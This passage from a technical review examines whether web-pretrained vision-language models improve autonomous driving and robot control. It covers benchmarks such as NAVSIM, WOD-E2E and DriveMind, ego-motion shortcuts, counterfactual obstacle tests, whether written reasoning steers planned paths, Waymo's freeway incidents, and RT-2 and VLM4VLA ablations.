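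The comparison is still uneven because the VLM trained on text and recorded paths as well as images, while the vision-only encoder trained only to fill in hidden parts of images. That training seems to have hurt the encoder, since its score fell from 88.88 to 87.45.

A bigger limitation is that ViT-large also starts from pretrained weights. The experiment compares pretraining on images and text with pretraining on images alone, so it can't show how much either improves on no pretraining. Ang and colleagues did not train the vision-only encoder from scratch because the VLM necessarily starts from a large pretrained model, and comparing it with an untrained encoder would have been less realistic. That is reasonable if the aim is to choose an encoder, but measuring the benefit of pretraining requires an untrained baseline.

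The VLM also gives the planner 2,800 vectors for each image, while ViT-large gives it only one. A single vector could easily leave out a traffic cone or a half-hidden pedestrian. That loss would produce the same pattern of wins even if language didn't help.

The VLM stayed frozen during the planner's imitation training, while the vision-only encoder was trained along with the planner. Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning can distort pretrained features, so freezing might explain some of the VLM's advantage. However, the VLM's earlier driving training had already changed its features.

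NAVSIM is also only partly closed-loop. The car follows the policy's plan, but other road users don't react to it, and the policy never replans from the position it reaches, so mistakes can't compound as they do on the road. The benchmark is therefore a better test of whether a policy recognizes an unusual scene than of whether it has learned a shortcut.

VLM-based planners still fail in work zones. *CLAP* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows ReCogDrive, whose training recipe Ang and colleagues followed, planning a path into a temporary work zone. Zhu and colleagues collected difficult moments at four locations. In those moments, the planned path was on average 1.585 metres from the human driver's. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained extra inputs, called soft prompts. A separate prompt for each location reduced the error to 1.317 metres. A single prompt for all four locations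 was trained on four times as many difficult moments, but it reduced the error only to 1.430 metres and made planning worse in ordinary moments. These failures evidently don't share one simple fix. But Zhu and colleagues picked the moments partly because the planner did badly in them, so the errors don't show how often such a model fails or whether a vision-only model would do worse.

### Waymo's collection of rare scenes

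Most driving benchmarks contain mainly ordinary traffic. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that the robotaxi company Waymo built from unusual scenes. Waymo used written rules and language models to search driving logs for candidates, and people then removed the ones that weren't unusual. In a check on 6.4 million miles of driving, the automatic search kept 0.1% of the miles, and human review cut that to about 0.03%. The dataset has 4,021 segments of about 20 seconds each, in categories such as construction, animals or furniture on the road, and cyclists losing control. Of these, 2,037 are for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing.

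Researchers often score a planned path by its distance from the path the recorded driver took. This works badly in an emergency, where braking and swerving may both be sensible. Xu and colleagues instead had trained raters choose three possible paths for each scene and score them from 0 to 10. A planned path earns points for being close to one of them:

$$s = s_{\text{rater}} \times 0.1^{\max(r-1,\;0)}$$

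Here $s_{\text{rater}}$ is the rated path's score, and $r$ is the larger of the sideways and lengthwise errors after each is divided by the error allowed in that direction. At 11 metres per second or more, the allowed errors are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five seconds. They shrink to half these values at low speeds. The scoring takes the best result from the three paths at each time, averages the two times and raises any result below 4 to 4.

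Suppose a fast-moving car plans a path 1.2 metres to the left of a path rated 10. After three seconds it is slightly outside the allowed error and scores $10 \times 0.1^{0.2}$, or about 6.3. After five seconds it is within the allowed error and scores the full 10, so its average is about 8.2. A car that goes straight on where every rated path turns scores 4. The expert driver's own path averages only 8.13 on the validation scenes, so the scale is narrower than it looks.

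For a baseline, the Waymo team fine-tuned Google's pretrained model Gemini Flash on the training scenes and no other driving data. The model received one combined picture from eight cameras, a route command and three seconds of the car's own motion, a cue that can itself become a shortcut. The winner of the public challenge in 2025 was also a VLM, Poutine, from Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025), in *Poutine*. Xu and colleagues report these scores on the test scenes:

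| Entry | Approach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash, fine-tuned | VLM | slightly below 7.543 |
| Swin-Trajectory | Small image network | 7.543 |
| AutoVLA | VLM | 7.556 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion planner | 7.717 |
| HMVLM | VLM | 7.736 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion planner | 7.779 |
| Poutine | VLM | 7.986 |

The rankings don't clearly show that web pretraining gives a large advantage in rare scenes. Poutine, a VLM, is at the top, but a diffusion planner beat every other VLM, and the fine-tuned Gemini model scored slightly below a small image network that predicts the path directly. The entries also used different driving data. HMVLM and the Gemini baseline trained only on WOD-E2E, while the other VLMs and both diffusion planners added other datasets.

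The benchmark also tests a milder shift than one to situations missing from the fine-tuning data. Its scenes are rare in everyday driving, but the same search produced the training and test scenes, so a model fine-tuned on the training set has already seen about two thousand examples of the kind it will be tested on. Some cities appear only in the test set, which adds a little novelty.

### What Poutine's ablations show

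Poutine starts from Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM with three billion parameters. Rowe and colleagues first trained it on CoVLA, which contains 83 hours of ordinary traffic in Japan, and then on the 11 hours of WOD-E2E training scenes. For many of the images, a much larger VLM wrote captions explaining why the driver took the recorded path. A final stage of reinforcement learning used the raters' scores from fewer than 500 validation scenes and raised the test score from 7.91 to 7.99.

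They also removed parts of the training to see what each contributed. All of these scores are for the validation scenes, before reinforcement learning:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters, no driving training | 5.59 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters, no driving training | 5.40 |
| Trained on Japanese driving only | 7.74 |
| Trained on WOD-E2E only | 7.95 |
| Trained on both, without captions | 7.94 |
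| Trained on both, with captions | 8.12 |

Web pretraining alone isn't enough for driving. Without driving data, both versions of Qwen scored closer to the minimum score of 4 than to the expert's score, and the larger one did slightly worse. Driving data account for most of the improvement. But the ablations don't include a model of the same size trained on driving data from scratch, so they don't measure how much pretraining helps.

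The model trained only in Japan is the most interesting for long-tail shift. It learned from ordinary driving on the left side of the road, then scored 7.74 on unusual American scenes, where traffic drives on the right. Supporters of broad pretraining would predict this kind of result, but without a version trained from scratch, there's no way to tell how much of it came from Qwen and how much from the 83 hours of driving data, which were more varied than one might expect.

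Captions added 0.18 points. They came from a VLM with 72 billion parameters, so Poutine may have gained some pretrained knowledge from the training text as well as from its starting weights. Writing out the reasoning before driving didn't help. The score was 8.08 with it and 8.12 without it. This fits poorly with Xu and colleagues' suggestion that written reasoning may be what lets VLMs benefit from extra driving data. The benefit could still come from training on the reasoning, even if the model doesn't write any while driving.

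### Adding explanations and instructions

The driving model in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes in several camera views and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation of what to do and why, and then plans the next six seconds. In difficult cases, it planned up to 12% more accurately than a baseline that produced only paths. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters.

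NVIDIA designed the explanations to avoid a form of causal confusion in the training text. An annotator who has watched the whole clip may cite something that hadn't happened yet when the driver acted. Other datasets give reasons such as sunny weather or a wide road, which have little to do with the decision. NVIDIA's annotators chose the moment of decision first and then named only causes that were already visible.

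However, this comparison tests the value of reasoning, not web pretraining. The backbone, Cosmos-Reason, is a VLM that NVIDIA had already trained on 3.7 million questions about images and video, including 24,700 about driving videos. For *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA added another 100,000 driving examples labeled with important objects and reasons for the next action. Performance also improved as the model grew from half a billion to seven billion parameters, but that doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining either.

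*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divides driving between two models. The first writes a detailed instruction based on the road scene, such as to slow down and move slightly left around a construction site. The second turns the instruction into a path. In the CARLA simulator, SteerVLA scored 4.77 points higher than SimLingo, the best earlier system, on a benchmark of 220 scenarios. On a subset with rare situations such as accidents and blocked intersections, the difference was 8.04 points.

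These tests are fully closed-loop, which makes them more demanding than NAVSIM. But both systems start from the same small pretrained VLM, so a difference in web pretraining can't explain the gain. In the ablation, SimLingo scored 85.94 on the full benchmark. Using two models with SimLingo's original instructions raised this to 88.81, and adding more detailed instructions and scene descriptions raised it to 90.71. Gemini wrote the detailed instructions, so here too a large pretrained model contributed through the training data.

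When Gao and colleagues showed Gemini a construction site directly, it described the scene roughly correctly but struggled to say what the car should do next. Their own model, trained on driving examples, gave a usable instruction. It isn't ready for a real car, because each decision takes 2.51 seconds on their hardware, during which a car going 50 kilometres an hour travels about 35 metres.

*CoReVLA* also mixes the two sources of improvement. In it, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen on driving questions and then on moments when a human driver had to take over in a simulator. They report a driving score 7.96 points above earlier methods. Because the takeovers are examples of situations the model had failed to handle, training on them is a practical way to improve driving in rare scenes, but the resulting score is a poor test of what the model had learned beforehand.

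None of these studies isolates the effect of web pretraining. Ang and colleagues come closest, but they compare two pretrained encoders. The others measure gains from adding driving data, explanations or instructions to a pretrained model. A study could isolate the effect by training Poutine's network from random weights on the same driving data. It wouldn't need to be enormous, since Rowe and colleagues trained Poutine on both driving collections in about 34 hours on four graphics processors. The network with random weights would probably need longer to reach a similar score on ordinary roads.

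### Robotaxis in construction zones

Rare scenes also cause trouble for driverless cars already in service. On November 5, 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and that Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

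Similar incidents in the spring had already led Waymo to stop freeway rides and recall its fleet. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the recall notice gave two possible causes: the software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or it didn't recognize the construction zone. Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway rides in July.

Waymo uses broadly pretrained models, but public information doesn't connect them to these incidents. One of these models, Genie 3, is used in its simulator, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, and Waymo adapted it to generate scenes its cars have never encountered, such as an elephant on the road or a tornado. This uses web knowledge to create rare examples for the driving system,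 which is different from building that system on a pretrained backbone.

Passengers can also talk to Gemini in some of Waymo's cars, but the assistant can't control the vehicle's movement or route (Gangwar, 2026, *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration*). The Gemini model that Waymo fine-tuned for WOD-E2E was a research baseline, and its score doesn't measure how well the fleet drives. The fleet also uses sensors other than cameras. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says cameras alone are insufficient.

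The incidents therefore aren't evidence for or against broad pretraining. Outsiders can't tell from the public accounts which part of the system made the mistake, whether that part was pretrained, or how a version without pretraining would have driven. The type of failure is also uncertain. Failing to recognize a closure would fit long-tail shift, but recognizing it and then prioritizing another hazard would be a failure to weigh two things the system had already detected. Waymo also had experience with construction zones by November, since they were a category in its 2025 dataset and the reason for its June recall.

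## Do fine-tuned driving models plan from the road or from their own past motion?

A driving model can plan well in ordinary traffic by continuing the car's recent motion. A car doing 10 metres per second on an open road will usually be about 30 metres further on in three seconds, whatever its cameras show. A good planner has to use this ego history, unlike the dashboard light. Relying on it becomes a shortcut when the plan stays the same even though something on the road requires it to change.

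### Planners without cameras

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a planner that works without camera input. This small network receives 21 numbers that encode the car's recent path, velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. They tested it on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 real driving scenes of about 20 seconds each. The test is open-loop, meaning the researchers compare the plan with the path the human driver took, but no car follows it.

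The blind planner's average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, the best camera-based planner in the comparison. VAD collided slightly less often (0.14% against 0.19%), but the difference is two or three samples out of 4,819. Zhai and colleagues call their own planner an "impractical toy" and attribute its success to the benchmark.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the past path from the inputs because a human driver had produced it. With only the car's current motion and the command, the blind planner still had an average error of 0.35 metres. VAD did about as well only because it also received the car's motion. Without that input, its error was 1.25 metres, worse than the 0.83 metres for going straight at the current speed. Blanking all of VAD's cameras but keeping the motion input raised its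 error only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed it received raised the error to 3.19 metres.

This is partly because 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving. The cameras still helped. With blank images, VAD's collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, and its plans crossed the edge of the road more often (up from 2.47% to 3.71%). Some newer comparisons, such as the one in *VLGA* (2026), list planners with and without ego status separately.

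A planner that extrapolates from the car's past motion drives poorly when it has to control the car. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, using nuPlan, which has 1,300 hours of recorded driving and a simulator that can carry out a planner's decisions for 15 seconds. They gave a small network the car's last two seconds of motion and the centre line of its route, but no information about other road users. In open loop, where plans are compared with the recorded driving, it had the best score in the comparison, 86 out of 100. In closed loop, where the simulator carries out the plans, it scored 50 when other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and 54 when they reacted to traffic ahead. A rule-based planner more than twenty years old scored 38 in open loop but 76 and 77 in the two closed-loop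 tests.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, found that giving a planner less information about the car's motion could improve its driving. A planner given the car's history scored 90 in open loop and 61 in closed loop, while a version given only the car's current position and heading scored 81 and 86. In scenes they chose because a rule-based planner did badly in them, the second version again scored lower in open loop (71 against 87) and higher in closed loop (68 against 52). They also tried a less drastic remedy than removing speed entirely, which was to hide the speed, acceleration and steering inputs at random during training. That planner scored about 87 in open loop and 86 in closed loop.

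### The DriveMind experiments

None of these planners started from a VLM pretrained on web-scale data. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such models take the same shortcut, using DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 training samples built from nuPlan. Each sample separates what the model must see in the images from what it receives as text. The images come from eight cameras at a single moment. The text gives the car's current state, its motion over the past three seconds and the next point on its route. The model writes a description of the scene and a driving decision, then the car's positions for the next three seconds. GPT-4.1 wrote the example reasoning from nuPlan's annotations and the recorded path.

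Song and colleagues fine-tuned the VLMs Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6, along with the driving model OmniDrive, on versions of this data with different parts removed. They tested on 14 kinds of scene, with 200 examples of each. All scores are for three-second plans:

| Model and inputs | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, all inputs, with reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Qwen, all inputs, no reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
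| Qwen, no images, no reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Qwen, no past motion | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| Qwen, no past motion or current state | 57.70 | 81.32 |
| Qwen, no motion or route | 54.56 | 79.19 |
| LLaVA, all inputs, with reasoning | 92.22 | 91.32 |
| LLaVA, no images, no reasoning | 93.03 | 92.87 |
| OmniDrive, all inputs | 92.96 | 92.47 |
| OmniDrive, no motion or route | 57.32 | 79.69 |

Qwen did as well without camera images as it did with eight cameras. Without images, its plans also ended about as close to the human driver's (0.98 metres away, against 1.02 with images), but it collided slightly more often than the version with images and reasoning (2.45% against 2.15%).

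Two models with the same score may still work differently, so Song and colleagues also changed the inputs of the model trained with everything. When they replaced its images with images from a contradictory scene, it scored 92.36 in open loop and 92.27 in closed loop. When they replaced the decision in its written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, it scored 92.39 in open loop and 92.17 in closed loop. The scoring compares each plan with the path that matches the original motion data, so a high score after an image swap means the model mostly followed the motion data.

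However, the open-loop score is coarse. A three-second plan can be up to 6 metres from the recorded path without counting as a miss, so a plan that stops the car 5 metres too late can still get a full score. The swaps may have changed the plans more than the scores show.

Reinforcement learning on 1,000 new samples didn't remove the dependence either. Applying it directly to the original Qwen raised the open-loop score from 31.50 to 77.84, but without motion and route inputs, the score after the same training was only 27.84. This was worse than the original model, as Song and colleagues say, but only in open loop. In closed loop, the model without those inputs scored 55.44, against the original's 36.99. Reinforcement learning slightly lowered both scores for the model that had already learned to write reasoning.

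The reward may explain this result, because it mainly measured how closely a plan matched the recorded positions and speeds. If extrapolation already matches these well, the reward favours it. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) also rewarded a planner for staying close to the human driver's path, but the planner had to drive in simulation and deal with its own mistakes. Information about the car's motion improved this planner, a small network without broad pretraining, but hurt planners trained only on recordings. *CarPlanner* (2025) similarly reports that hiding parts of the car's history during training helped a planner trained by imitation but harmed one trained by reinforcement learning. Whether motion becomes a shortcut therefore seems to depend on how the planner is trained as well as on its inputs.

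### A false sideways velocity

Song and colleagues also devised a probe that needs no further training. It takes a scene, leaves the images alone and makes the car's stated velocity slightly wrong. If the car's speed is $v_i$, the probe adds a sideways velocity of $\delta v_i$, where $\delta$ is a small fraction. The model plans once with the correct velocity and once with the false one, and the researchers measure the distance between the two endpoints, $\mathbf{p}_i$ and $\tilde{\mathbf{p}}_i$. They then divide it by the distance the false velocity would carry the car over the planning time $T$:

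$$\text{RID} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lVert \mathbf{p}_i - \tilde{\mathbf{p}}_i \rVert}{\delta\, v_i\, T}$$

RID stands for relative intervention degree. For a car moving at 10 metres per second, with $\delta = 0.1$, the false sideways velocity is 1 metre per second, which would carry the car 3 metres sideways in three seconds. RID is 0 if the endpoint doesn't move and 1 if it moves 3 metres.

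The researchers ran the probe in 300 scenes on the Qwen model trained on reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. At $\delta = 0.02$ the endpoint moved by 0.55 metres on average, a ratio of 1.00. At $\delta = 0.1$ it moved by 5.89 metres, a ratio of 2.17, so the model was overreacting to the false velocity. It may have taken the sideways reading as the start of a turn, because cars hardly move sideways relative to their heading except when they turn.

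Better descriptions of the scene didn't help much. Song and colleagues trained another version with an extra reward for mentioning the relevant traffic lights, signs and nearby road users. It learned to mention most of them, but at $\delta = 0.1$ its endpoint still moved by 5.77 metres.

A second probe mirrored the car's history in the text but left its current state and the images unchanged. For example, a car that had been moving over from the left was described as moving over from the right. Both Qwen and OmniDrive then planned a manoeuvre in the opposite direction. In every Qwen output the researchers inspected, the written reasoning still justified the direction supported by the images, but the planned path went the other way.

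They also tried the false velocity on GPT-4o, a larger general-purpose model that they had not fine-tuned for driving. Its endpoint moved by 2.55 metres at $\delta = 0.1$, a ratio of 1.35, even when it described the scene correctly. GPT-4o is an old model, but the result suggests that fine-tuning isn't the only source of the problem, since a pretrained model may already rely too much on a stated velocity when it plans a path.

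### What these results can show

A blind model's high score may reflect the benchmark more than how sighted models plan, because motion history partly reflects what the human driver saw. A driver approaching a red light has often begun to slow down, so a blind model can continue the slowing without seeing the light. This weakens the evidence from harder scenes too. The blind Qwen did as well as the sighted one in scenes that Song and colleagues class as hard (91.53 against 91.31 in open loop), but most of these are turns, lane changes and busy streets, where the driver may already have begun to respond.

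The closed-loop test doesn't settle the question because it lasts at most three seconds and other road users replay their recorded movements. The human driver's motion is still a useful guide for much of that time. On a longer drive, the motion history would come from the model's own decisions, so a blind model that had failed to brake would have no deceleration in its history to continue.

Extrapolating from past motion works less well on other benchmarks. On NAVSIM, a planner given only the car's own motion scores 65.6, while a fine-tuned VLM with eight billion parameters scores 91.0, according to *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures* (2026). The VLM could hardly have reached that score without using its cameras. On Bench2Drive, which has 220 closed-loop routes in CARLA, *DriveMamba* (2026) lists Zhai and colleagues' blind planner with a driving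 score of 18.05 and no completed routes. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that open-loop testing can still be useful and that the real problem is the choice of scenes and metrics.

The low scores without motion data are also ambiguous. DriveMind's images are stills from one moment, so they don't show the car's speed. If a model plans for 10 metres per second when the car is doing 14, its three-second plan will end 12 metres short even if it interprets the road perfectly. Removing the route also removes information about where to turn. The drop from 92.56 to 54.56 shows that these inputs matter, but an excellent driver would lose points without them too.

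The false velocity has a similar weakness. It disagrees with the rest of the car's history, but a still image can't show that it is wrong, so a model might reasonably rely on it. However, the images show the lane, and a car that really was drifting sideways should steer back into it. Moving the endpoint by almost 6 metres, well over a lane's width, is therefore a bad response whether the velocity is true or false.

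The image swap and the mirrored history are already a kind of crossed test, since each pairs a scene with motion that belongs to another. They show that the plan often follows the motion rather than the scene. They don't show what happens in rare scenes, where a broadly pretrained model is supposed to have an advantage. Testing that requires a scene where the car must do something its past motion doesn't suggest, such as stop for a stationary obstacle after a stretch of steady driving. Comparing the model's plan with its plan for an otherwise identical scene without the obstacle then shows how much difference the obstacle makes.

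### An obstacle and an empty road

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, ran this kind of test on Alpamayo-1.5, the successor to NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1. They created pairs of CARLA scenes with the same place, camera views and car motion, but put a stationary obstacle in the lane in only one scene of each pair. They used six kinds of obstacle, placed 8 to 30 metres ahead.

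At the first six sites, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the space the obstacle occupied, as did 65.0% at six new sites. The model's visual features contained information about the obstacle, since a linear classifier could use them to tell the two versions of a scene apart almost perfectly. Most paths planned from 8 metres away slowed almost to a stop, so the model also reacted to the obstacle, but too late.

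Some of these obstacles were too close to avoid. To find out how many, Cercola and colleagues gave the model's path generator the obstacle's exact position and steered it towards plans that stopped in time, without changing the model's weights. The share of bad paths at the first six sites fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and all the remaining bad paths started 8 metres from the obstacle. So the model could have planned to stop in about three quarters of the cases where it didn't.

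The problem persisted when the model could keep replanning. In simulations reconstructed from real drives, the researchers either let the car ahead continue or made it stop. In the 24 scenes where the model had to brake to avoid the stopped car, its speed was about 2 metres per second lower than in the same drive without the stop, but it still hit the car in 13. It never hit the car when that car kept moving.

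This is the best evidence so far that a pretrained driving model can detect a hazard and give it too little weight. Cercola and colleagues also found that removing the car's history in 120 real clips changed the planned distance along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The ratio was about 12 in 120 clips of unusual events, such as work zones. These results are harder to interpret, because any planner would struggle to choose a distance without knowing its speed. The cameras mattered much more relative to the history for steering than for distance, so the shortcut appears to affect braking more than staying in the lane.

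In another 273 real scenes, the planned distance correlated with the car's speed (0.645) but hardly at all with the distance to a stationary object (0.009). Most of these objects were cars parked at the kerb, which didn't require braking, so a good human driver might well show the same pattern.

The obstacle test doesn't fully separate causal confusion from long-tail shift. Human drivers seldom approach a stationary obstacle in their lane at speed, so the model may have had little training on what to do. A follow-up test could keep the obstacle and current speed the same but give the model a history in which the car was already braking. If the model then stopped in time, the steady history in the original test would be the likely cause of its failure. If it still hit the obstacle, inexperience with the situation would be a better explanation.

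Leaving out ego history isn't a sufficient fix by itself. VaVAM, which plans from video without a separate motion input, collided in the same scenes and at the same rate as Alpamayo-1.5, and it left the road in most runs. The two models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the missing input, and video reveals motion anyway. Senna, which uses a VLM to make driving decisions, chose to slow down or stop in 12% of cases both with and without a stopped vehicle ahead, even though it often mentioned the vehicle in its answer. But changing the speed in its input changed how often it chose to brake.

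These experiments show that the shortcut can persist in models with extensive pretraining. None of them includes the same network trained from scratch, so we can't tell whether pretraining makes the shortcut weaker or stronger.

### Does the written reasoning steer the car?

Many driving VLAs explain what they are about to do before they plan a path. If the path followed the explanation, pretrained knowledge expressed in words could help the car drive. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, point out that comparing models trained with and without reasoning doesn't show whether a particular model's path depends on what it has written. Song and colleagues come closer by swapping decisions, but they report only the resulting scores, not how far the paths moved.

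Manalu and colleagues therefore edited the explanations of four driving VLAs and measured how much the path changed. An edit might turn "nudge left" into "nudge right". They subtracted the change caused by a harmless paraphrase, to exclude sensitivity to wording, and compared the remaining change with the effect of blanking the cameras.

Blanking the cameras moved the paths of all four models by more than 2 metres on average, so they do use camera input. Changing the meaning of the explanation had 14% to 19% as much effect in Alpamayo-1.5, but only about 3% on average in AutoVLA and ORION. Deleting the explanation or replacing it with meaningless filler had a larger effect on those two models, about 16%, so they seem to depend more on having some text there than on its being correct. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), however, found that the reasoning had no measurable influence on Alpamayo-1.5.

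A model may be right to respond only slightly to an edited explanation, because the images still show the original road and a sensible planner should ignore a false explanation that contradicts them. Explanations the model generated itself are a fairer test. When AutoVLA's explanation included going left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset. For Alpamayo-1.5, the path matched in only 71 of 155 cases. That count may understate how often Alpamayo-1.5 follows its explanations, because a small move to the left on a road that bends right can still end on the right.

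Cercola and colleagues avoided this difficulty by looking at braking. They placed a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead of the car and turned it from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of Alpamayo-1.5's explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the average planned path became 0.41 metres longer. Turning the vehicle changed the images as well as the explanations, but the plans still didn't get shorter when almost every explanation called for a stop.

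## Do robots generalize better when they start from a pretrained model?

In direct comparisons, robots handle new objects and scenes better when their networks start from a pretrained VLM than when the same networks start from random weights. None of the driving studies made this comparison. The size of the benefit is less certain, because a very large network trained from scratch on a modest number of demonstrations is a weak baseline. The tests also measure long-tail shift far more than causal confusion, where a robot relies on the wrong cue.

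### RT-2 and web knowledge

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) made the original claim that a robot policy can use knowledge from the web in *RT-2*. They fine-tuned two Google VLMs, PaLI-X and PaLM-E, on demonstrations that 13 robots had collected over 17 months in an office kitchen. They also co-trained the VLMs on their original web data, so robot data made up only half to two thirds of the training mix.

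They compared the result with RT-1, a network of 35 million parameters that learned from the same demonstrations without a VLM. The scores are success rates in per cent:

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 (PaLI-X, 55 billion) | RT-2 (PaLM-E, 12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| New objects, backgrounds and surroundings | 32 | 62 | 62 |
| Symbols, reasoning and recognizing people | 17 | 60 | 40 |

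The last row covers instructions that rely on concepts missing from the demonstrations, such as moving a can near the number 3 or an apple to the cup of the same colour. All three models do equally well on familiar tasks, so RT-2's advantage on the other tasks isn't just greater skill. But RT-2 is also hundreds of times larger than RT-1, and PaLM-E's original training data included robot images similar to some of the test scenes, though without the robots' movements.

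To isolate the effect of pretraining, Brohan and colleagues trained a PaLI-X network with five billion parameters from scratch. It succeeded in 9% of the tests with new objects, backgrounds and surroundings. The same network succeeded in 42% when it started from pretrained weights, and in 44% when they also kept training it on the web data. With 55 billion parameters, the two pretrained versions succeeded in 52% and 63%.

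The jump from 9% to 42% probably overstates the benefit of pretraining. RT-1 had no VLM pretraining either, and it scored 32% on the same tests, so the large network without pretraining did badly partly because it was too large for the data. The fine-tuned five-billion-parameter model beat RT-1 by only 10 points. The ablation also left out familiar tasks, so the large network without pretraining may never have learned to pick things up reliably.

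Other kinds of pretraining didn't help. Brohan and colleagues also tried RT-1's network with two image encoders that other researchers had pretrained for robotics, VC-1 and R3M. These versions scored 10% and 12% in the new situations, well below the original RT-1, and also did worse on familiar tasks.

RT-2 didn't learn new movements from the web. It did poorly at wiping with a towel, folding, and grasping objects by a particular part such as the handle. In a pushing task, it went to the correct object, a pen, but the pen rolled off the table. This limits how much web pretraining can help with long-tail shift. A robot might recognize a cup lying on its side in a sink but be unable to pick it up if no demonstration included a suitable grasp.

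### One design, nine backbones

VLAs usually differ in so many ways that their backbones are hard to compare. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts nine pretrained VLMs into the same simple design. The VLM receives an image, an instruction and one extra trainable token, and a small network converts the VLM's final representation of that token into the next few movements. The added parts make up less than 1% of the parameters, and fine-tuning updates the whole model.

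The policy takes one camera image as input, without a reading of the arm's position. Zhang and colleagues left out this reading so that the policy couldn't learn to predict movements from the arm's state, the way driving models extrapolate from the car's own past motion.

The tests used three simulators. In Calvin, the robot trains in three scenes and then works in a fourth, where the colours and objects differ. It attempts five tasks in a row, and the score is the average number it completes. In SimplerEnv, the policy learns from recordings of a real robot arm but performs four tasks in simulation. In Libero, the robot attempts ten long tasks.

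For three of the backbones, Zhang and colleagues also trained the same network from random weights. In a separate experiment, they kept the pretrained vision encoder frozen while they trained the rest:

| Backbone and test | Pretrained, fully trained | Pretrained, vision encoder frozen | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Calvin | 3.856 | 2.855 | 1.381 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Calvin | 4.057 | 2.823 | 1.769 |
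| PaliGemma-1, Calvin | 3.506 | 0.495 | 1.129 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, SimplerEnv | 48.0% | 24.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SimplerEnv | 46.8% | 25.5% | 18.2% |
| PaliGemma-1, SimplerEnv | 55.3% | 13.3% | 14.5% |

Pretraining more than doubled the score in every case. Since the architecture and the demonstrations were the same, this is better evidence than the comparison between RT-2 and RT-1. But both tests used scenes that looked different from the training data, and as in RT-2's ablation, there are no scores for familiar scenes, so the results don't show whether pretraining helps more in unfamiliar scenes than in familiar ones. The networks without pretraining also used the settings chosen for the pretrained models, which may not suit them, and Zhang and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound.

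### Why a better VLM may not make a better robot

If pretrained knowledge carries over to control, more capable VLMs should make better robot policies. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern only in Calvin, where the correlation between a VLM's general ability and its score as a policy was 0.84, compared with −0.36 in SimplerEnv and −0.19 in Libero. Kosmos-2, the smallest model at 1.7 billion parameters, came last in Calvin (3.096), first in SimplerEnv (60.4%) and a close second in Libero (55.0%). A Qwen model with 31 billion parameters scored only 44.8% in SimplerEnv.

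These correlations are rough. With nine models, the two negative values are indistinguishable from zero. Zhang and colleagues had to estimate general ability from different question-answering tests for different model families. Each SimplerEnv score is the best result from several checkpoints and comes from 96 trials, which gives a standard error of about five percentage points, so small differences between backbones in that simulator mean little. Even so, a strong link between general ability and control should have shown up in more than one simulator.

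More relevant training didn't help either. Zhang and colleagues built policies from VLMs with extra training in skills that seem useful to a robot, such as pointing to a location, judging distances and answering questions about robot recordings. Training on one such dataset improved performance on its own test by 60%. Yet all seven versions did slightly worse in Calvin than the original VLMs, with losses of 0.009 to 0.181 tasks.

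The trouble seems to lie in the vision encoder. Qwen2.5-VL-3B completed about one fewer task in Calvin when its vision encoder was frozen, while freezing the word embeddings made almost no difference (3.849 against 3.856). PaliGemma did worse with its pretrained encoder frozen than when the whole network started from random weights. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that freezing helps only when the pretrained features already suit the task.

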